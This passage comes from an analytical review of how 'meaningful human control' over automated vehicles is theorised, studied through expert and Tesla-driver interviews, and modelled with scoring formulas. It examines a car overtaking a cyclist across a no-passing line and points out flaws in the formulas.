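The second premise has support in the texts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying the bearers of reasons helps to determine which people are in control of a system. The third premise is the decisive one. Suppose that a car brakes for a cyclist. The fact that braking prevents an injury is a reason to brake, and if reasons are agent-neutral, it is a reason for the driver, the designer and the legislator alike. In that case the car responded to a reason that everybody has, so we cannot ask whose reason it was.

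A utilitarian might reply that these people still differ in what they can do. The driver can press the pedal, while the designer could only have chosen a better sensor three years ago, so the same fact gives them reasons for different actions. This seems right, but it helps the tracking condition very little, because it distinguishes people by their opportunities and knowledge, which is what the tracing condition examines.

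Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward for defenders of the theory. They can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which he sees as a drawback because so many moral theories include such reasons. They can let the system track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody in particular, but then they can no longer appeal to theories of individual responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they can stop claiming that tracking helps to assign responsibility and leave that task to tracing alone. He prefers the last option, and for vehicles it seems to give up the least. An engineer can still use the proximity scale to work out what a car should respond to, but should not expect to learn from it who is to blame after a crash.

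His proposal that cars should track normative reasons is harder to accept without limits. Kozlovski agrees that a car should not help its owner take revenge by driving over a neighbour's flower bed. But the trip to the casino is also a bad idea, so a car that responded only to good reasons would refuse both.

### Four properties for designers

None of this gives a designer much to work with. Cavalcante Siebert and many co-authors at Delft, including engineers, computer scientists, designers and a philosopher, therefore looked for properties that a design team could check.

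Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider a car that can complete a whole trip by itself in normal conditions, but whose driver must stay alert throughout and be able to take over. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy, and the car does not check whether the driver is watching.

They begin by extending the operational design domain from where a system can work to where it ought to work. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but it is meant for hammering nails. For a car, this moral operational design domain might include safety, shorter travel times and the independence of elderly people. These reasons will sometimes conflict, and because people disagree about morals, the domain's boundaries will stay unclear. They therefore want humans, not software, to decide when a system may depart from those boundaries. Kozlovski adds that a list of permitted reasons does not determine what to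 do when those reasons leave the choice open.

People and software also need compatible models of the situation and of each other. If the driver believes the car is in charge while its software treats her as in charge, nobody is driving. Designers must decide how detailed the software's model should be. A pedestrian's position and path may be enough, or the car may also need to estimate the pedestrian's age and intentions.

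The next property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority over the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability to use it. A supervising driver has full authority because she can brake or steer at any time, but her ability to do so declines with her attention. If the car alerts her only at the last second, she has almost no ability to respond. If she still bears full responsibility, the design is at fault. A passenger with no steering wheel has almost no authority over the manoeuvres, so she should bear almost no responsibility for them.

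Finally, what the system does should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who know they are morally responsible. An engineer who sets a minimum following distance should realise that she is making a moral decision. After a collision, an investigator should be able to find that decision and the person who made it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did.

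Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four is not enough to guarantee such control. Each property comes in degrees, and they offer no general threshold, advising instead that each context be studied closely. They also point out that the properties do not guarantee good behaviour, because people who are fully aware of their responsibility can still design a system to do something wrong. Researchers continue to use the list, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study, cites it among the frameworks that put tracking and tracing into practice.

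## Interviews: what experts and drivers expect a vehicle to respond to

The proximity scale puts reasons in order, but the reasons have to be identified first. Suryana (2026) looked for them in interviews in his Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. He and his co-authors asked 18 experts what an automated vehicle should take into account. They also searched long interviews with Tesla drivers for signs that the car had or had not done what its driver had reason to want.

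### Eighteen experts and thirteen kinds of reason

The researchers wrote to 35 experts, whom they found through their professional networks and referrals from earlier interviewees. Eighteen agreed to take part, twelve from universities and six from industry. Their fields included motion planning, safety assurance, ethics, traffic psychology and law. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel, so Suryana presents the results as Western views.

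The interviews took place online. The interviewer read the questions aloud, did not comment on the answers and offered clarification only on request. The interviews began with broad questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan.

When coding the answers, Suryana and his co-authors separated what an expert wanted the vehicle to do from the reason for it. For example, slowing down near pedestrians is a behaviour, and the pedestrians' safety is the reason for it. When an expert gave no reason, the coders inferred one from the context. They then assigned each reason to one or more of four layers (norms and values, plus Michon's strategic, tactical and operational layers) and grouped similar reasons into thirteen categories. The last four interviews added no new categories.

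The following table gives an example of each category and the layers at which experts described it: norms (N), strategic (S), tactical (T) and operational (O).

| Category | What an expert wanted, for example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey traffic signals and signs | N, T, O |
| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and avoid threatening movements | N, T |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to cut emissions | N, S |
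| Fairness | Give people the same protection whatever their wealth | N, S, T |
| Efficiency | Take account of a passenger's wish to arrive sooner | S, T |
| Acceptance | Drive so that passengers stay comfortable with the technology | S, T |
| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | N, S, T |
| Safety | Leave extra room where something blocks the view | N, S, T, O |
| Interaction management | Signal manoeuvres so that others can anticipate them | N, S, T |
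| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | S, T |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the surroundings, even on a routine drive | O |
| Control transition | Warn the driver clearly and in good time before a takeover | O |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on the driver to stay alert | O |

Suryana also places the categories on a chart, with the four layers on one axis and three time scales (real time, the trip and the long term) on the other. Colours show which people each reason refers to. One expert described efficiency as something to maintain throughout a trip. It refers to occupants who want to arrive, designers who balance speed against other aims, and other road users, whom a hesitant car holds up. Acceptance develops over many trips, as passengers decide whether to trust the technology. A takeover warning helps the driver at the moment when control passes to her, and the designers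 determine whether she gets it in time.

A chart with two axes can show time and complexity separately, which the proximity scale cannot. For example, a pedestrian judges immediately whether a car is behaving threateningly, but she relies on general expectations shared by her whole society. The two axes are not fully independent, though, because the coders considered a reason's time scale when they assigned its layer.

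The layers were also hard to apply. The researchers measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. One pair reached 0.77 for norms and another reached 0.62 for tactical reasons, but agreement was only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational reasons. Kappa can be low because coders rarely use a label, and the experts gave few operational reasons. Even so, an engineer who wants to build the four layers into a vehicle should be concerned that coders working from the same list could hardly agree on which reasons were strategic. The final assignment is a consensus that the authors reached by discussion.

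Suryana reports that norms tend to involve distant groups, such as lawmakers and the public, while reasons at the other layers tend to involve occupants and designers. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the coders also considered who had a reason when choosing its layer. He finds other road users, however, across the whole range from norms to operations, so we can infer little about how distal a reason is from the fact that it concerns a cyclist.

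The list shows what kinds of reason experts can think of, but not how common each one is. In answer to the opening questions, only one expert mentioned the environment, only one mentioned takeover warnings, and continuous control and vigilance both came from one traffic psychologist. The list also doesn't show that these are good reasons. The researchers were looking for normative reasons in Veluwenkamp's sense, but an interview can only collect what people believe are normative reasons. If all 18 experts had overlooked some danger to motorcyclists, that danger would still be a reason for the vehicle to slow down.

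Some of the reasons depend on the person's role. Takeover warnings and the driver's alertness matter most at Levels 2 and 3. Suryana expects conflicts among fairness, efficiency and comfort to matter more at Levels 4 and 5.

Others depend on the place. One expert pointed out that cyclists in the Netherlands keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road, whereas a cyclist who followed only the rule "do not harm" would stop whenever a pedestrian might cross. People in California might consider the Dutch practice improper or even immoral. A vehicle designed with equal concern for pedestrians in both places would therefore have to give way differently in each.

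### A cyclist on the way to a meeting

After the opening questions, the experts watched a short video in which a passenger is riding to an important meeting in an automated vehicle. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will arrive on time, in 20 minutes. It then comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. The opposite lane is empty at the moment, but the vehicle isn't allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines, and there is no safe passing zone in sight.

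Suryana and his co-authors asked what the people on the road would do next and why. Many experts also said what the vehicle ought to do, without being asked directly. Those who expected it to stay behind the cyclist mostly said that its makers had programmed it to obey the rules, or that overtaking would be unsafe. Only one expert, the study's only expert on the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that it *should* stay behind.

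Several others thought the car should overtake. A car that crawls behind a bicycle frustrates its passenger and the drivers behind it, and can also stress the cyclist. Some experts therefore saw safety as a reason to overtake, because passing would restore the flow of traffic, while others saw it as a reason to wait.

Five experts expected a human driver to take over and overtake by hand, even though the description of the video mentions only a passenger. They seem to have imagined a car with a driver supervising or on standby, where the conflict largely disappears because the software can obey the rule while the person breaks it. Experts who assumed that nobody could take over brought up other reasons, such as emissions and public acceptance. The role that experts imagined for the person affected which reasons they thought the vehicle had to deal with.

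The experts then ranked the intentions of three people. The cyclist wants a safe distance from the vehicle, the passenger wants to get to the office on time, and the road policymaker wants everyone to keep to their lanes for safety. One expert declined to rank them, arguing that legal and safety obligations, not preferences, should decide the matter. Twelve of the other 17 put the cyclist first, five put the policymaker first, and none put the cyclist last.

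From the rankings and the open answers, Suryana derives an order of priority:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users, here the cyclist, comes first.
2. The vehicle should obey traffic rules by default. It may depart from them if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm a collective interest, provided that it can do so in full safety.
3. Comfort, efficiency and other values count only where safety allows.

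He adds that any departure from the rules should serve the public good, not only the convenience of the people on board. An earlier version of the study, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), reached much the same order from the open answers alone.

The cyclist's place at the top is fairly secure, but the policymaker's lead over the passenger is narrow. The published totals are possible only if the experts gave three different rankings. Seven must have chosen cyclist, passenger, policymaker; five chose cyclist, policymaker, passenger; and five chose policymaker, cyclist, passenger. The most common ranking put the policymaker last. A majority of ten to seven placed the policymaker above the passenger, but two experts switching that order would have reversed the result.

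The wording of the question also favoured the cyclist, whose concern was safety, over the passenger, who only had an appointment. If the passenger had been on the way to hospital, the experts might well have answered differently. The experts were also speaking for other people, so although they can tell us that a cyclist's safety matters, they can't tell us whether cyclists would rather have a car pass them across a double yellow line or follow them for a mile.

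Suryana thinks these answers resemble Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's procedure, in which a distal reason can override a proximal one. But the experts' order conflicts with that procedure. A traffic law is more distal than the passenger's wish to be on time or the cyclist's wish to be rid of the car behind her, so rule 1 would keep the vehicle behind the line. Most of the experts who said what the vehicle should do disagreed. A defender of rule 1 could reply that protecting vulnerable people is a more general value than any traffic law, and therefore more distal. This reply would not cover the experts who wanted to cross the line for traffic flow or comfort. They seem to have considered how much was at stake and for whom, and the scale from proximal to distal does not measure that.

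The requirement that a departure from the rules serve the public good would be hard to check, because the same manoeuvre relieves the cyclist and gets the passenger to the meeting. A check would need to establish whether the vehicle would still overtake if the passenger were in no hurry, and whether it would wait if only the passenger stood to gain. Suryana later simulates the manoeuvre, giving such reasons numerical scores.

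### When Tesla drivers felt that the car followed their reasons

The experts were discussing an imaginary vehicle. To get evidence from people who supervise a real one, Suryana and his co-authors used interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, Tesla's Level 2 systems. One of the co-authors, Nordhoff, had collected them to study why drivers disengage automation. The participants came mainly from Tesla groups on social media, and the interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers excluded four interviews in German, leaving 99.

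These drivers were unusual. They were interested enough in their cars to join groups about them, and Tesla used safety scores to select who could try FSD Beta. Tesla also warned them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

None of the questions mentioned meaningful human control, so the researchers used a program to find relevant passages in the transcripts. It searched for places where a word for a driving task, such as "brake", was followed within 20 words by a word such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then read each passage and judged how the driver felt and whether the car had done what the driver had reason to expect. They considered only tactical and operational reasons, such as wanting a smooth lane change. The table gives the totals for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

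| What the driver expressed | Passages in which the car followed the driver's reason | Passages in which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

In these passages, no driver felt unsafe when the car did what they wanted. This is not very surprising, since a complaint that the car brakes dangerously shows both that the driver felt unsafe and that the car went against her reasons. We learn more from the 13 passages in which drivers felt safe even though the car had not followed their reasons. Some of these drivers relied on their own ability to step in. One said they felt very safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override sudden braking.

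Another driver said Autopilot would move into a lane that did not yet look faster, but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because the driver had not expected the manoeuvre. But the driver presumably also wanted to arrive sooner, and the car served this more distal reason better than the driver would have alone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio might well count that as a success. Because the study left out strategic reasons, it could not distinguish a car that ignores its driver from one that follows the driver's plan in a way the driver did not expect.

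In a further analysis, Suryana and colleagues compared what drivers said about four safety features with Tesla's own descriptions of them. Lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring worked as described and satisfied drivers in more than 80 percent of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. Drivers reported phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and one had to take over to avoid a piece of wood that the car had not detected.

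Drivers never viewed a feature positively when it failed to work as Tesla described. But a feature could work as described and still go against what the driver wanted. One driver complained that the car slammed on the brakes for a vehicle turning some 200 metres ahead that would easily have cleared the road in time. Another's car kept to its lane but passed parked vehicles so closely that the driver found it stressful. In these cases the car tracked the manufacturer's reasons but not the driver's, so we need to specify whose reasons we mean when we ask whether a car tracks human reasons.

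### What drivers accept and what they do

Suryana and his co-authors examined the tracing condition by turning Tesla's instructions to drivers into criteria. They classed staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel as knowledge, being able to correct the car as capability, and maintaining responsibility for its operation as moral awareness.

Drivers were formally aware that they were responsible, and some strongly disagreed with the suggestion that they did not maintain control and responsibility for the car. But Suryana found that this awareness did not ensure that they supervised properly. As they came to trust the system, they grew complacent and followed the safety instructions inconsistently. How well they followed them varied with their confidence and with whether they were using Autopilot or FSD Beta. Nordhoff and colleagues had earlier reported that some Autopilot users behave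 like passengers and, in extreme cases, fall asleep at the wheel.

One of the propositions Suryana put forward for his doctoral defence goes further, claiming that human operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. His interviews can't establish a claim this strong, since people may also feel responsible out of habit or conscience. But if it is even roughly true, makers of Level 2 systems have a problem, because each improvement in the car's driving gives the driver less reason to feel responsible.

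Two drivers' remarks show that automation can make a driver a better or worse supervisor, even when it keeps the lane as the driver wants. One trusted FSD to stay in its lane, so he or she no longer paid close attention to the car's position. The other had also stopped thinking about the lane, but used the freed attention to look further ahead for hazards.

Suryana concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. He concedes that this was predictable, since Tesla assigns all formal responsibility to the driver while the software's decision logic remains opaque. In his view, the interviews are valuable because they show where control fails and why formal responsibility isn't enough to secure it.

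The conclusion also depends on the criteria. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing what the software will do next, so hand position is weak evidence of knowledge. The researchers examined only drivers, because Tesla's terms make them responsible, but an engineer could satisfy the tracing condition instead. The interviews can show that many drivers are poor candidates for satisfying it, but not that nobody does.

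A more basic limitation is that the evidence consists of what drivers said. A driver who claims to be always alert may be sincere but mistaken, and one who complains that the car braked for nothing may have missed a real hazard. The reason drivers give afterwards for taking over may also not be why they did so at the time. Suryana and his co-authors recommend combining such accounts with the vehicle's records, which they later did in a driving simulator.

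### Supervising and riding on the same drive

The Tesla drivers were always supposed to be supervising, so their interviews cannot show how people's view of a vehicle changes when they no longer have to. In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people experience both having to supervise the vehicle and not having to, on a single drive of about 90 minutes in the San Francisco Bay area. The researchers were from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The participants were aged 22 to 62, drove frequently and did not work in the car or technology industries.

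Test leaders imitated a Level 2 and a Level 4 system, using a steering wheel and pedals hidden at the back seat. They told the participants this only after the drive. At Level 2, the car helped with speed and lane keeping while participants remained responsible. If they took their hands off the wheel or stopped paying attention, the car warned them and switched the assistance off unless they responded within ten seconds. At Level 4, which was available only in dense traffic, they could do whatever they liked. When the congestion cleared, they had a minute to get ready to drive again.

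After the drive, Novakazi and colleagues asked the participants to describe the two systems and how they differed. About half of the statements concerned what the driver has to do, how much attention she has to pay and how much control she has. The rest concerned the vehicle's operations, abilities and limitations or, least often, the traffic and type of road. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that designers should distinguish levels of automation from the user's point of view, whereas the usual classifications start from the technology. They also cite a survey by Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but had trouble with the levels in between.

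The participants may have emphasized control and attention partly because the researchers had told them twice before the drive that they were responsible at Level 2 and could relax at Level 4. The hidden human driver made the test realistic enough for participants to experience both supervising and riding, but it also meant that they were judging human driving. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how people understand those two roles than of how they would react to an automated car that brakes for no reason.

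The participants also had no reason of their own to make the trip, which was a round trip through rush-hour traffic chosen by the researchers. It is therefore not surprising that they described who was driving and how much attention driving took, rather than where the car was going or why.

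## Formal models: calculating whether behaviour fits human reasons

Interviews can show which reasons matter to people, but engineers must express those reasons as numbers before a car can act on them. Since 2019, researchers, most of them at Delft, have tried to measure how closely automated driving fits human reasons. In one of the latest models, the car crosses into the oncoming lane after following a cyclist closely for about twelve seconds. Whether this is good behaviour depends on what the twelve seconds represent.

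### Counting what the driver has to know

The first attempt measured the demands on the driver but not the car's behaviour. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, counted what each SAE level requires of a person. They used Rasmussen's (1983) division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. People exercise skills without conscious attention, follow rules they have learned and recall, and need knowledge to work out a response to an unfamiliar situation.

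Their baseline is someone who has just passed a driving test in Europe. They took 128 skills, from checking the tyres to merging into traffic, from a European working group's list of what such tests should cover, and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They found no such list for unfamiliar situations, so they compiled 65 kinds of behaviour, such as correcting oversteer, from descriptions of advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many of these demands remain, and how many new ones appear, as automation increases.

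| Demands on the person | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 | 0–40 | 0–39 |
| Rules | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 | 29–51 | 0–29 |
| Knowledge | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 | 0 or more | 0 (uncertain) |

A driver supervising a Level 2 system needs 14 fewer skills and four fewer rules than a driver at Level 0, but faces 16 more demands on her knowledge, such as understanding how she and the system divide the work. Adding up all the demands gives 447 at Level 0 and 445 at Level 2. These totals are crude because they count checking the oil the same as merging, and Heikoop and his co-authors acknowledge that some behaviours may matter more than others. Still, the totals suggest that supervising changes the driver's job without making it lighter.

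The ranges at Level 3 are wide because the number of skills a driver needs depends on the operational design domain. If the system works only in traffic jams, she may still need every skill required at Level 2. If it worked on all roads, she would need only 43, mostly to prepare for the trip. But a Level 3 driver is also the fallback, and she needs all 128 skills when she takes over. Heikoop and colleagues consider it misplaced to expect this of her, because people lose skills they don't use.

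Only the first column is based directly on documents. For Levels 1 and 2, Heikoop and colleagues examined eight driver-assistance systems and worked out which demands each one removes. The figures for higher levels are largely estimates, marked with question marks, and none of the figures were tested on drivers. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that the present levels fail the tracking condition, since Level 3 requires more than a driver can intend, let alone perform. Their count does not establish this, because the same list of skills could apply to a car that follows the driver's wishes and to one that ignores them. The count is better evidence about tracing, which requires a person who understands the system. A driver who has lost the relevant skills and knowledge is poorly suited to that role, and they suggest designers or control-room operators instead.

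### Control as a sum

A year later the car's own behaviour entered the calculation. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, defined the amount of meaningful human control as follows:

- control = tracking + tracing
- tracking = safety score + duration score
- tracing = knowledge × capacity

Each score and each factor has a maximum of 1, so control has a maximum of 3.

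In their simulation, a Level 4 car that wants to travel at 12 metres per second comes up behind a cyclist who rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side. The safety score depends on the car's speed and on its distance from the cyclist and the centre line. The duration score represents the driver's wish for a short trip, and it falls as the car takes longer to get past. The car overtakes when

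2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > duration.

A low duration score therefore makes overtaking easier. Suppose the car has full capacity and is at its starting knowledge level of 0.4. If the duration score is 0.6, the car needs a safety score above 0.75 to overtake. If waiting has reduced the duration score to 0.3, a safety score just above 0.375 is enough. Experience also lowers the required safety score. A car whose knowledge is close to 1 would overtake at a safety score of little more than 0.3, even with the duration score still at 0.6.

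Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters of up to a minute each. Once the car had started to overtake, it completed the manoeuvre blindly. If the cyclist swerved into its path, the model recorded a bad experience, which reduced the car's capacity and made it leave slightly more room the next time. Bad experiences became rarer over the encounters, and the total score for control rose.

The formulas guarantee part of that rise, because knowledge increases with every encounter, whatever happens in it. It is also odd to count the car's experience as knowledge, since tracing requires a *person* who understands the system. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers know their role, and leave moral awareness out of the calculation. Because the formulas add tracking to tracing, a car that nobody understood could still score 2 out of 3, although the theory makes both conditions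 necessary.

Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that they know of no evidence for or against adding the two conditions or weighting them equally, and that their parameter values are arbitrary. They left out laws, norms and values because of their complexity. They also warn against reading much into the absolute numbers. The safety formula as printed cannot have produced those numbers. It adds the logarithms of two ratios of distance to speed, divides the result by 5 and replaces anything negative with zero. With about 1.2 metres of room and a speed of 12 metres per second, neither ratio gets much above 0.1, so both logarithms are negative and the safety score is always zero. A car with that score would never overtake, but the simulated car did, so the program presumably used a different form of the formula.

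### A score for each party

Suryana brings back the traffic rule that Calvert and Mecacci left out. He uses much the same situation he showed the experts, with a slow cyclist ahead and a line the car may not cross.

His car has an ordinary planner, which searches for the path with the lowest total cost. Paths have a higher cost if they are long or jerky, pass close to obstacles or enter areas that traffic rules forbid. A controller turns the chosen path into steering and acceleration. The cost of entering the oncoming lane is normally so high that the planner treats the lane as almost impassable.

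Suryana adds a supervision layer. At every time step it calculates a score between 0 and 1 for a policymaker, a cyclist and a driver, where 1 means that the car's behaviour fully satisfies that party. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner has to search again. It may then temporarily lower the cost of the forbidden lane, so that a path across the line becomes available. The scores work like this:

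- **Policymaker.** The score is 1 while the car is on its own side of the centre line. When the car is *x* metres over the line, the score is exp(−0.2*x*).
- **Driver.** The score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After *t* seconds at that range it is exp(−0.2(*t* − 10)). It returns to 1 whenever the gap exceeds 12 metres.
- **Cyclist.** The score is the product of safety and comfort. Safety is 1 when the car is more than 8 metres away and should fall as it comes closer. Comfort is 1 until the car has spent 5 seconds within 8 metres, and then exp(−0.2(*t* − 5)).

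For the driver, we can find the moment of replanning by setting the score equal to the threshold:

exp(−0.2(*t* − 10)) = 0.7

*t* − 10 = −ln(0.7) / 0.2 ≈ 1.8

*t* ≈ 11.8 seconds

Suryana reports that the car replanned at 11.5 seconds because the driver's score had fallen below 0.7. The formula gives a score of 0.74 at that time, but this small discrepancy doesn't change the outcome.

Without the supervision layer, the simulated car followed the cyclist all the way, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. By then the driver's score was close to zero and the cyclist's had gradually fallen, while the policymaker's had stayed at 1. With the layer, the car crossed the line, passed the cyclist, returned to its lane and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the manoeuvre, but all three were back at 1 afterwards.

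Suryana took the distances and times from studies of how cyclists and drivers behave, but the rest is more a matter of choice. He uses exponential curves partly because they are simple and partly because Tversky and Kahneman found that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. That finding concerns how people judge risks, so it is little guide to how quickly a driver behind a bicycle loses patience. Nobody could have observed the threshold of 0.7 either, since these scores exist only in the model. The threshold matters less than the driver's tolerance. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would delay replanning only until 13.5 seconds, but a driver who tolerated 30 seconds of close following would delay it until 31.8 seconds.

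### What the formulas imply

The printed formula for the cyclist's safety contains a mistake. It gives the score at a distance of *d* metres as 1/exp(0.2(*d* − 8)), which is 1.8 at 5 metres and 2.7 at 3 metres. The cyclist would become more satisfied as the car came closer, and her score would exceed the maximum of 1. A car that stayed 5 metres behind her for 8 seconds would still get the full score, because the excess in safety would exactly cancel the loss of comfort. The same formula appears in the dissertation and in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, the preprint on which the chapter draws. The mistake is probably in the text and not in the program, since Suryana reports that the scores fell when the car came close. His next chapter reverses the two terms, which gives a sensible 0.55 at 5 metres.

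The corrected formula uses a single distance, whether the car is behind the cyclist or beside her, and the score drops below 0.7 once that distance is less than about 6.2 metres. This may be a reasonable limit for following a bicycle, but no car can leave that much room when passing one on a two-lane road 7 metres wide. Suryana's formal statement of the planning problem requires every party's score to stay at or above its threshold. No overtaking manoeuvre on such a road can satisfy that requirement, although in practice the layer only requests a new plan.

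The policymaker, by contrast, is very tolerant. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.705, just above the threshold. The policymaker's score also does not depend on how long the car stays over the line, although Suryana supports the score with the experts' view that the car should return to its lane promptly. Other parts of the planner would presumably bring the car back.

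The most serious problem concerns the driver. Suppose the car drops back and follows the cyclist at 13 metres. The policymaker's score is 1 because the car is in its own lane, and the cyclist's score is 1 because the car is more than 8 metres away. The driver's score is also 1 because the distance is more than 12 metres. All three scores stay at 1 however long the car follows the cyclist in this way.

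### Twelve seconds or twelve minutes

This is possible because Suryana describes the driver's reason as efficiency, or reaching the destination as fast as possible, but models it as impatience at following a bicycle closely. A driver 13 metres behind a cyclist is delayed as much as one 11 metres behind, so the driver's score does not measure efficiency as he describes it.

Suppose the woman on her forty-minute drive home is behind a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres per hour on a road with a limit of 30, the speeds Suryana uses in his next chapter. In each minute behind the cyclist, she covers a distance that would otherwise take ten seconds, so she loses 50 seconds. If she has ten minutes to spare before dinner, she can follow the cyclist for twelve minutes before she is late. Suryana's car would look for a way across the line after less than twelve seconds. The 17 seconds that the simulated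 car saved are less than 1 percent of her trip.

Calvert and Mecacci's model has the same weakness of describing a long-term aim for the driver but calculating a short-term one. They call the wish for a short trip a strategic reason, but they calculate it from the car's speed and the time it takes to pass one cyclist.

Impatience is a reason too, and a car that ignored it would be unpleasant to own. But it is much more proximal than the plan to be home for dinner, and a car can follow the plan without acting on the impatience. An engineer could represent the plan by comparing the expected arrival time with the desired one. The car would need the desired time as an input, which neither model includes.

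The score also doesn't depend on the person's role. Suryana uses "driver" to mean whoever is in the vehicle. Someone supervising the car could take the wheel and pass the cyclist herself, as several of the experts expected, but a passenger with no controls would depend entirely on the car. We might therefore want the car to give more weight to a passenger's impatience, or at least let her indicate that she's in no hurry.

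### Impatience against the traffic rule

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule procedure would have kept the car behind the cyclist, because the lane rule is a more distal reason than the driver's wish to get past. In Suryana's simulation, that wish led the planner to look for a path that broke the rule. The proximal reason took priority over the more distal one, which reverses the procedure's order. This is also hard to reconcile with the ranking that Suryana derived from his own experts, in which convenience comes last. He says that nobody has yet built that ranking into such a model.

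Because the model is explicit, we can check whether the car crosses the line to spare the cyclist the discomfort of having a car close behind. To do so, we keep the driver's score at 1, as if she were in no hurry. If the car follows at between 8 and 12 metres, the cyclist's score is also 1, and the car does not cross. If it follows at less than 8 metres, the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 in under seven seconds, and the planner looks for another path. But the car can legally relieve the cyclist's discomfort by dropping back. In this model, then, that discomfort is a reason to leave more room, and the car has reason to cross the line only if the driver or people behind are impatient.

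The supervision layer itself has no order of priority. A low score has the same effect whoever it belongs to, and Suryana stresses that the layer only signals a misalignment and does not determine the response. The planner relaxes the traffic rule by lowering the penalty for using the forbidden lane, which makes the model easy to change. A designer who agreed with the experts could let the planner lower this penalty when nothing else would relieve the cyclist, but not when the only low score is the driver's.

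The simulation does not contradict the theory as a whole either, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for procedures that favour some of the user's reasons. But a designer who chooses such a procedure should have an argument for it, and a wait of eleven and a half seconds is a weak one. The case for crossing would be stronger after several minutes, with a queue of cars behind and a clear view of the road ahead. The model does not include a score for the people in the queue, and Suryana concedes that a threshold cannot capture how human drivers judge oncoming traffic or visibility on a hilly road.

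### Four ways past a cyclist

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) propose a way to compare candidate paths when the supervision layer calls for a new one. The paper also forms the next chapter of the dissertation. Other researchers had built ethical principles into planners' cost functions, but critics objected that it was unclear how they had selected the principles or resolved conflicts between them. Suryana and his co-authors wanted a calculation that would let people inspect these choices.

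They first calculate each party's score at every step along a path and take the average, F. They then give each party a weight, *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate

total = B × (*w*₁F₁ + *w*₂F₂ + *w*₃F₃),

where B is a factor that should discourage designers from neglecting anybody. The method allows a party to have several reasons with weights of their own, but here each has only one.

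The scene comes from a real drive, in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a road with a no-passing line while a human driver overtook illegally. The simulated road has no oncoming traffic. The car can pass the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

When all three parties are weighted equally, passing with a small gap gets the highest total and staying behind gets the lowest. This result is uncomfortable because the highest-scoring path takes the car closest to the cyclist, and Suryana and colleagues describe that path as showing little concern for her.

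The formulas suggest why this happens. Suppose the car is on the centre line, 3 metres from the cyclist, and moves one metre further out. If her limit is again 8 metres, her safety score rises from 0.37 to 0.45, a gain of 0.08, while the policymaker's score falls from 1 to 0.82, a loss of 0.18. At equal weights, the loss outweighs the gain. Averaging over the whole path also makes a close pass look harmless because it is brief, even though the car is most likely to hit her as it passes. Using the lowest score on the path instead of the average would give that moment much more weight, and the dissertation allows for other ways of combining the steps.

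If the cyclist is given more weight, the car passes with a large gap, and if the policymaker is given more weight, it stays behind the cyclist. A slight adjustment of the weights can move the car from one side of the road to the other. Suryana and colleagues name the equal weights as a limitation but do not say which weights would be right. They also point out that a police officer may consider crossing the line simply forbidden, whereas in their formula it is a matter of degree.

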